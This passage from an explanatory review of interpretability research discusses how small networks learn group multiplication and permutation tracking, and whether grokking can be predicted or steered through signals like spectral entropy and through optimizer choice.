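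The ReLU discards negative sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to respond to those cases. Both neurons output zero only when A ends up in the fifth place, and otherwise they raise the logits of answers that put A elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and enough neurons of this kind can identify any permutation. Neurons for other subgroups work the same way.

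Stander and colleagues supported this account in several ways:

- **Coverage.** More than 99.2% of the neurons had inputs that followed the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most followed them almost perfectly.
- **Deletion.** Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The other two fell to 98% and 99%.
- **Signs.** Reversing the sign of one input's signal lowered accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%.
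- **Absolute values.** Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which catches both positive and negative sums, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

They found no representation matrices in the weights, apart from the 1 × 1 sign matrices, and no evidence that the neurons multiplied any others. They also showed that the best evidence for the matrix account fits their own. A network that uses cosets in effect counts how many cosets the right answer and a candidate c share. With cosets of the kind in the example, this count is the number of objects that both put in the same place, which is one more than the trace of the standard representation. We therefore can't tell from the logits which account is right.

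The matrix and coset accounts can also give different answers on whether two networks are the same. Some neurons follow the cosets of D10, a subgroup with ten elements. Their weights came from one of the two 5 × 5 representations in some runs and from the other in other runs, but Stander and colleagues found that the neurons behaved identically either way. These are two circuits under the matrix account but one under the coset account.

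Networks trained from different seeds still differ under the coset account. Every network had a few sign neurons and a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one object, but many also had neurons for a mixture of other subgroups, sometimes only one or two per subgroup. Strong universality therefore fails under both accounts.

### An explanation that contains both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research groups had described the neurons correctly but missed some structure. Their explanation starts from a ρ-set, a set of points that each matrix of a representation rearranges without moving any point outside the set. For the permutations of four objects, one example is the corners of a tetrahedron. Any rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, and each of these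 has a 3 × 3 matrix. The standard representation of S5 works the same way with five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

Each neuron has two of these points, b and b′, and a direction a. For a permutation x, the matrix ρ(x) moves b to one of the five points, and the neuron's input weight is that point's position along a. The weight therefore takes only five values, one for each coset, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above. It is also a linear combination of the entries of ρ(x), which is the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues prove that any input weights with both patterns must have this form.

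The whole circuit has at least one neuron for each pair of points. For inputs x and y, it gives the candidate answer z the logit

f(z) = −Σ b·ρ(z)b′ × ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′],

summed over all pairs (b, b′), where a dot between two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The formula gives z a logit that depends only on how z differs from the right answer. Every correct answer therefore has the same lead over its competitors.

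This explains why the perceptrons learned the standard representation much more often than standard-sign, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices and standard-sign gives a lower loss for the same weight norm. The smallest ρ-set has five points for standard and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second, and the perceptrons had only 128. For S5, ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the 50 seeds learned them. In the transformers, which had 512 neurons, two of the four S5 seeds learned standard-sign. That fits the explanation, although four seeds are very few.

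### Proving that an explanation works

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by asking how much accuracy each one could guarantee. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy, but anyone can do that without understanding the network. A good explanation should allow a shortcut, which works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. With ρ-sets, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
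3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

They trained 100 perceptrons on S5. Checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set shortcut took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. A shortcut based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the coset account leaves many details of the weights unspecified and a proof has to allow for the worst case.

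The failures show that seeds affect how tidily a network carries out the algorithm. In some networks, the direction a differed between neurons that should have shared it. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the sum with fewer neurons, much like Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. Excluding both kinds left 55 networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7%.

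The same reasoning may connect the two tasks. In addition mod 59, the smallest ρ-set on a circle has 59 points, so a complete circuit for one frequency would need 3,481 neurons. Researchers usually study networks with about 512 neurons, which would have to approximate the circuit.

### Where the disagreement stands

As of 2026, the remaining disagreement is about how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in the individual neurons of every network they examined. The three-step matrix algorithm still describes which answers get high logits, but no evidence supports it as a description of how the ReLUs work. The coset account describes single neurons well but doesn't determine how they combine.

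The evidence from interventions is weaker than it first appeared. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results went in the same direction. Such tests are therefore better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

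Their own explanation covers about half of their S5 networks. The McGill group's conjecture that approximate cosets extend to all groups is closer to the coset explanation, but it still has the problem that an approximate coset can be very large.

### Tracking a sequence of permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a longer version of the task, in which transformers read a sequence of permutations and report the arrangement of the objects after each one. Many other tasks that require tracking a changing situation, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as this one when there are at least five objects. Some of the models started from random weights, and others were pretrained language models.

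The obvious method is to apply the permutations one at a time, but a transformer that does one step per layer runs out of layers. Li and colleagues found no evidence of this method, or of one that computes the whole result in a fixed number of layers. Across different model sizes, designs and kinds of pretraining, the models learned one of two others:

- **The associative algorithm.** Since (ab)(cd) = ((ab)c)d, a network can multiply neighbouring permutations first. After one layer, each position holds the product of the last two permutations, after two layers the last four, and after three layers the last eight. Twelve layers could in principle cover 4,096 permutations.
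- **The parity-associative algorithm.** The network first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes only a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is. With five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. The network then finds the remaining information by grouping, as in the associative algorithm.

Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. The first is probing, which trains a linear classifier to read a quantity from the network's internal signals at each layer. If the network computes parity as a first step, the classifier can read parity perfectly after a few layers, long before it can read the full arrangement of a long sequence. If the network uses the associative algorithm, the classifier can read parity only when it can also read the arrangement, if at all.

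Probing shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The second measurement, activation patching, tests this. The experimenter changes the first permutation in a sequence, so that the network gives a different answer. Then they copy the signals from the original run into the altered run, at one layer and for a stretch of positions from the start of the sequence, and check how far the original answer returns. The score is

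[LD(patched) − LD(altered)] / [LD(original) − LD(altered)],

where LD is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. It is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if the original answer returns completely.

With the associative algorithm, the stretch that one has to copy to restore the answer doubles in length with each layer, because the effect of the first permutation has spread that far. With the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether the first permutation's parity changed. If it stayed the same, the pattern is the same as for the associative algorithm. If it changed, the final position already holds the wrong parity after the first few layers, and only copying the whole sequence fully restores the answer. Averaged over both cases, the score rises to about half over the shorter stretch and reaches 1 only when the copy includes the final position.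 Li and colleagues also found supporting evidence in the networks' attention, errors and training curves.

They describe the choice between the two algorithms as highly random. Each algorithm has a characteristic series of sudden drops in training loss, and training on an intermediate task can make one algorithm more likely.

The algorithm a network learns also sometimes makes a large difference to its accuracy on long sequences. Networks seem to have trouble reliably carrying out the grouping step of the parity-associative algorithm. Part of the reason may be how they store the information that remains once they have computed the parity. The form of this information varied between runs, and Li and colleagues describe the way the networks compute it as brittle and perhaps partly memorized.

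### What varies in each case

Nearly every network that learned the S5 or S6 table used parity, through the sign representation, and often learned it first. But among the state-tracking models, only some runs compute parity, and doing so changes the rest of the computation.

| Task | Algorithm | Components | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, transformers with ordinary attention | Probably the same, carried out more or less neatly | Frequencies differ | Timing of each phase differs |
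| Group multiplication | Same general method, with about half of S5 networks departing from the best explanation of it | Representations or subgroups differ, in kind and number | Differs when the components differ |
| Tracking permutations | One of two | Storage of the information beyond parity differs | Training loss drops in a different pattern for each algorithm |

As with the clock and the pizza, whether the state-tracking models learn two different algorithms depends on the level of description, since the second could be called a version of the first with a shortcut added. But state-tracking models can be tested on sequences of permutations longer than those in training, where a difference that the seed helped to decide can become a difference in accuracy. The other tasks don't allow this test. The table for S5, for example, has only 14,400 entries, so two networks that fill it in perfectly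 give the same answer on every valid input.

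## Can the outcome be predicted early or steered?

Some measurements taken long before held-out accuracy rises give a rough forecast of whether a network will generalize, or when. They distinguish training settings better than random seeds, and none identifies which algorithm a network is learning. Steering works better than prediction, at least for the delay before generalization. In one study, changing the weight-update rule altered that delay more than twentyfold and changed how many neurons took part in the computation, but apparently left the algorithm the same.

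### Oscillations in the training loss

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find settings that lead to grokking without training each network for thousands of steps. The researchers had noticed that training loss tends to oscillate in networks that later generalize, so they asked whether oscillations in the first 400 steps could predict grokking.

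To measure oscillations in the loss, they treat the loss as a signal over time, filter out its smooth trend and compute the energy of what remains. This energy is close to zero when the loss falls smoothly and high when it jumps up and down. They trained two-layer transformers on addition mod 97 over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, then mapped both the early energy and the validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar for several training fractions.

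This is weak evidence that grokking can be predicted. Notsawo and colleagues compare the maps by eye and give no threshold, error rate or number of seeds. They did not choose a cutoff on some settings and test it on others, and comparing settings cannot show whether the signal distinguishes lucky seeds from unlucky ones. They also write that either a positive or a negative correlation with generalization could be informative, which makes the proposal hard to refute. High learning rates increased the oscillations without leading to generalization.

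Their rule for giving up on a run can stop one that would later grok. They fitted a curve to the grokking times of successful settings and proposed stopping any run that had not generalized 1,000 steps after the time the curve predicts. For half of the table, the curve predicts about 1,500 steps, so they would stop a run at about 2,500. The grokking run they plot for that fraction needed about 7,000.

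They also limited the size of the gradient, which makes the spikes in the loss smaller. The networks still generalized, but later, so large spikes are not necessary for generalization. Notsawo and colleagues relate the oscillations to slingshots, the loss spikes that later studies traced to limited numerical precision. If the early oscillations have the same origin, the forecast may also depend on numerical precision.

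### Spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* proposes a signal from inside the network. The researchers feed 512 training pairs to a one-layer transformer and record the 128 numbers from which it computes its logits. They find the share s_i of the variance that lies along each of the 128 principal directions and calculate

H = −(Σ s_i ln s_i) / ln 128.

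This normalized spectral entropy, H, is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it all lies along one. An even spread over m directions gives H = ln m / ln 128, so a value of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 directions and 0.61 to about 19.

The researchers trained networks from ten seeds on 20% of the table for addition mod 97, with a weight decay of 1. Held-out accuracy reached 99% after 14,360 steps on average, by which point the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609. They call 0.609 a critical threshold and report that every run crosses it before generalizing, by 1,020 steps on average.

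The threshold of 0.609 is only the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and the ten values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Some seeds therefore generalized while their entropy was still above the threshold, as did three of the five seeds in a repeat of the experiment. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements.

The threshold also changes with the task. It was 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction mod 97 and 0.655 for permutations of five objects. On permutations, the drop came before grokking in only five of ten seeds. (The paper reports the same threshold and mean grokking time for multiplication and subtraction, which may be a copying error.) To set the threshold for a new task, someone would first have to train some networks until they grok.

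To test whether falling entropy causes generalization, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's signals into each example's signals during training. This delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps over ten seeds. When they also matched the weight norm to that of ordinary runs, the delay grew to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 seeds grokked within 50,000 steps. But mixing also makes every training example harder to classify, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. The researchers acknowledge that it may also affect the gradients in ways they did not measure.

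### Forecasting the remaining time

The researchers fitted a curve that converts the entropy into the number of steps left before grokking:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The curve gives about 13,300 remaining steps at an entropy of 0.78 and about 4,700 at 0.70. Over 1,428 measurements from the ten seeds, it explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time, compared with 7% for a similar fit using the weight norm. The 95% band for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, so a forecast at an entropy of 0.70 would range from 0 to about 10,700 steps.

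The comparison with other predictors omits the simplest one, the number of steps already trained. The five seeds of the repeat experiment grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. For the four fastest, a linear fit on steps already trained would explain about 89% of the variance in the time left before grokking. Adding the slow seed lowers this to about 12%. The step count is therefore enough for typical seeds, and entropy would be most useful if it identified slow seeds early, but the paper does not report how well it does that.

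*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tests the curve on unseen seeds by fitting it to nine and predicting the grokking time of the tenth. The mean error was about 3%, but this was measured one step before grokking, when simply predicting that grokking was imminent would also have been accurate. Predictions first came within 20% of the true grokking time about 12,000 steps in advance, which is a more useful measure. But a forecast can become accurate and then inaccurate again, and someone watching the run would not know when it was accurate.

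All ten seeds used the same settings, so the test does not show whether the curve works at another weight decay or training fraction. The first-passage law has been tested more broadly, and its constants carried over to new learning rates and weight decays.

The entropy can also give a false alarm. In a perceptron trained on addition mod 41, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked after about 1,600. The researchers suggest that perceptrons have no built-in tendency to learn the right kind of structure. But other studies have trained many perceptrons that grok modular addition, so the settings are a more likely cause. Either way, a network can concentrate its signals in a few directions that don't help it with new examples.

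### Does any early signal identify the algorithm?

The same study uses a score called Fourier alignment to separate useful directions from useless ones. The researchers correlate each of the ten main directions with waves in a + b, take the best match for each and average the ten. The score rose from about 0.12 to 0.62 in the transformers as their entropy fell, but stayed near 0.05 in the perceptron that failed.

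The measure does not distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms, because both produce waves in a + b. A direction that follows the clock formula exactly would score 1, and one that follows the pizza formula would score about 0.90. The five transformers scored between 0.54 and 0.75 when they grokked, so scores varied more between seeds than between the two formulas. The measure could show which frequencies a network is settling on, since it matches each direction to a frequency, but the paper reports only the average.

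The strength of each frequency in the initial embedding is still the best early guide to which frequencies a network will use. The closest thing to an early signal of which algorithm it will learn is the pattern of drops in training loss in models that track permutations. None of the early-warning studies of modular addition tried to predict whether a network would learn the clock or the pizza algorithm.

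### Choosing the starting point

Experimenters can push a network towards the Clock or Pizza algorithm by setting the attention rate, and can make a frequency survive training by enlarging it in the initial embedding. They can also change when a network groks, as Liu and colleagues did by constraining the weight norm.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, propose speeding up a network's grokking by training a smaller network and copying its embedding into the larger one before training the larger one. Strong initial frequencies tend to survive, so the larger network would probably keep those of the smaller one. If so, the smaller network's seed would largely determine the frequencies of both.

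### Changing the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* changes the network's learning rule rather than its starting point. The learning rule here is the optimizer together with the method that calculates each weight's learning signal, normally the gradient. The main experiments train a perceptron with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on 60% of the addition table mod 31. Its input is the one-hot vectors for a and b, placed side by side.

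The researchers compared Adam, their reference, with eight other optimizers. They also tried deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's activity towards the right answer during training and each layer learns from the resulting change. Finally, they designed a rule of their own, called credit equalization. A neuron's credit is the length ‖g_j‖ of the gradient of its incoming weights. The rule replaces the gradient g_j by

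(g_j / ‖g_j‖) · [(1 − β)‖g_j‖ + β · ḡ],

where ḡ is the average credit in the layer. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 every neuron receives a signal of the same length, still pointing in its original direction.

The effective number of neurons, (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j², measures how widely a network spreads its computation, where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If two neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the rest have size 0, the result is 4/2 = 2. The delay in the table is the time from perfect training accuracy to 95% test accuracy.

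| Learning rule | Delay in epochs, three seeds | Effective neurons out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| LARS | 500 to 650 | 157 |
| Deep feedback control | 520 to 610 | 235 |
| Lion | 650 to 700 | 137 |
| RMSProp | 1,200 to 1,350 | 120 |
| Adafactor | 1,200 to 1,350 | 133 |
| Adam (reference) | 1,300 to 1,550 | 154 |
| Adam with equalized credit | over 1,350 | 254 |
| LAMB | 2,150 to 2,400 | 139 |
| Nero | 4,450 to 7,000 | 252 |
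| Muon | 7,450 to 7,800 | 134 |
| Shampoo | 12,200 to 13,100 | 142 |

Seeds trained with the same rule mostly had similar delays, while the slowest rule took more than 20 times as long as the fastest. Differences in settings probably explain some of this gap. The researchers ran most optimizers with the reference's learning rate and weight decay, which may not suit Muon or Shampoo, but chose the settings for deep feedback control with a grid search.

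Four other rules fitted the training set but did not generalize within 15,000 epochs. Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment send errors back through fixed random weights. The third, sign-SGD, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The fourth, built for the experiment, adds a disturbance in nearly the same direction at every step.

### A signal that separates rules but not seeds

Once a network has fitted its training data, its weights can still change slightly in some directions without affecting its answers to the training examples. Weight decay can shrink the weights along these directions while preserving the fit. One study called the length of this part of the weights q and tested it as an early signal on nine learning rules with three seeds each.

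At epoch 300, all 27 networks had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. By then, q was at most 22.0 in the networks that later grokked and at least 27.7 in the others. The total weight norm did not yet separate the two groups.

Each rule either grokked with every seed or failed with every seed, so q might have reflected only which rule a network was learning. The researchers checked this by varying one setting within a rule, with five seeds per setting. Networks trained with Adam and a weight decay of 0.0001 all grokked, although their q at epoch 300 averaged 31.3, well inside the range of the earlier failures. The researchers also weakened the constant disturbance in the rule that had failed. In the three weakest disturbance settings, two, four and four of the five seeds grokked. Within a setting, q differed by only about 0.1 between seeds and did not consistently predict which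 would grok.

This is the fairest test of these early signals, because the researchers tried q on settings other than those that had suggested it. Although q tracked the effect of changing a setting, no single cutoff worked across settings, and q did not identify the successful seeds.

### Did the algorithm change?

*Grokking Can Be Steered* concludes that every training rule that groks reaches the same clock-like algorithm. The logits of two networks trained with the reference rule from different seeds had a correlation of 0.446, which served as the baseline for comparing rules. Correlations between networks trained with different rules (the reference, equalized credit and deep feedback control) were 0.427 to 0.467, so changing the rule altered the logits about as much as changing the seed.

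This is a sensible baseline, but it is easy to match when two seeds agree so loosely. Matching it shows that the rule adds little variation beyond what the seed already causes, but the networks may still compute answers in different ways. The other optimizers mostly came close to the baseline too. Shampoo agreed least with the reference, at 0.339, compared with 0.407 between reference seeds in that experiment.

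In more direct checks, the cosine formula explained 57% of the variance in the reference network's logits, 42% with equalized credit and 90% with deep feedback control. Nanda and colleagues found 95% in their transformer. In the reference and equalized networks, the fitted formula alone still gave the correct answer for every held-out pair, so the unexplained part is not needed for the right answers.

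The researchers also tested for the pizza algorithm. Adding its formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial pizza logits, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every learning rule. But these perceptrons receive their inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with this design score like clocks even without attention. The design probably ruled out pizzas regardless of the learning rule. Comparing learning rules in transformers near the boundary between clocks and pizzas would better test whether a rule can change the algorithm.

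Equalizing credit in the learning rule spread the network's dependence over more frequencies. With only the six strongest of the 15 frequencies left in its input weights, the reference network was right on 86% of held-out pairs and the equalized network on 69%. Removing the four strongest instead lowered accuracy to 44% in the reference network but only to 73% in the equalized network. Both networks still relied more on their strongest frequencies than on random ones.

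### What spreading the work gains and costs

| Measure (addition mod 31) | Reference | Equalized credit |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons that pruning can remove, smallest first, with accuracy still at least 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
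| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

A network that spreads its computation across many neurons survives damage better but is harder to compress and slower to adapt to subtraction. The reference network has about 84 nearly unused neurons that it can use to learn a new task. When such neurons were removed before training on subtraction, it took 1,204 epochs instead of 652, losing about two thirds of its advantage. Neither network had a head start on multiplication.

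Some neurons go unused because this version of Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling the total. A neuron with a weak gradient therefore still gets a full-sized update, and most of that update shrinks its weights. The researchers confirmed this by changing each neuron's decay while leaving its gradient alone, which spread the computation across neurons as widely as equalizing credit did. When they rescaled the decay and gradient together, keeping their ratio fixed, the computation stayed concentrated.

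This also limits how widely the result applies, because AdamW, the usual choice in grokking experiments, keeps the decay separate from the gradient. In a transformer with Nanda and colleagues' design and settings, the effective number of neurons was already about 96% of the total, and equalizing credit did not change it. The effect did appear in a transformer with 4,096 neurons, and with subtraction, multiplication, permutations and several network widths. The researchers repeated several of the main comparisons with fresh seeds, so the effect on the spread of work is better supported than any of the forecasts.

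Steering also works after the network has generalized. With the reference rule, the network used nearly all its neurons when it first fitted its training data, then came to rely on fewer of them during the delay before grokking. Switching a grokked network to equalized credit raised its effective number of neurons from about 60% to over 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching an equalized network back to the reference rule made it rely on fewer neurons again, but this happened much more slowly and was still under way after 30,000 epochs.
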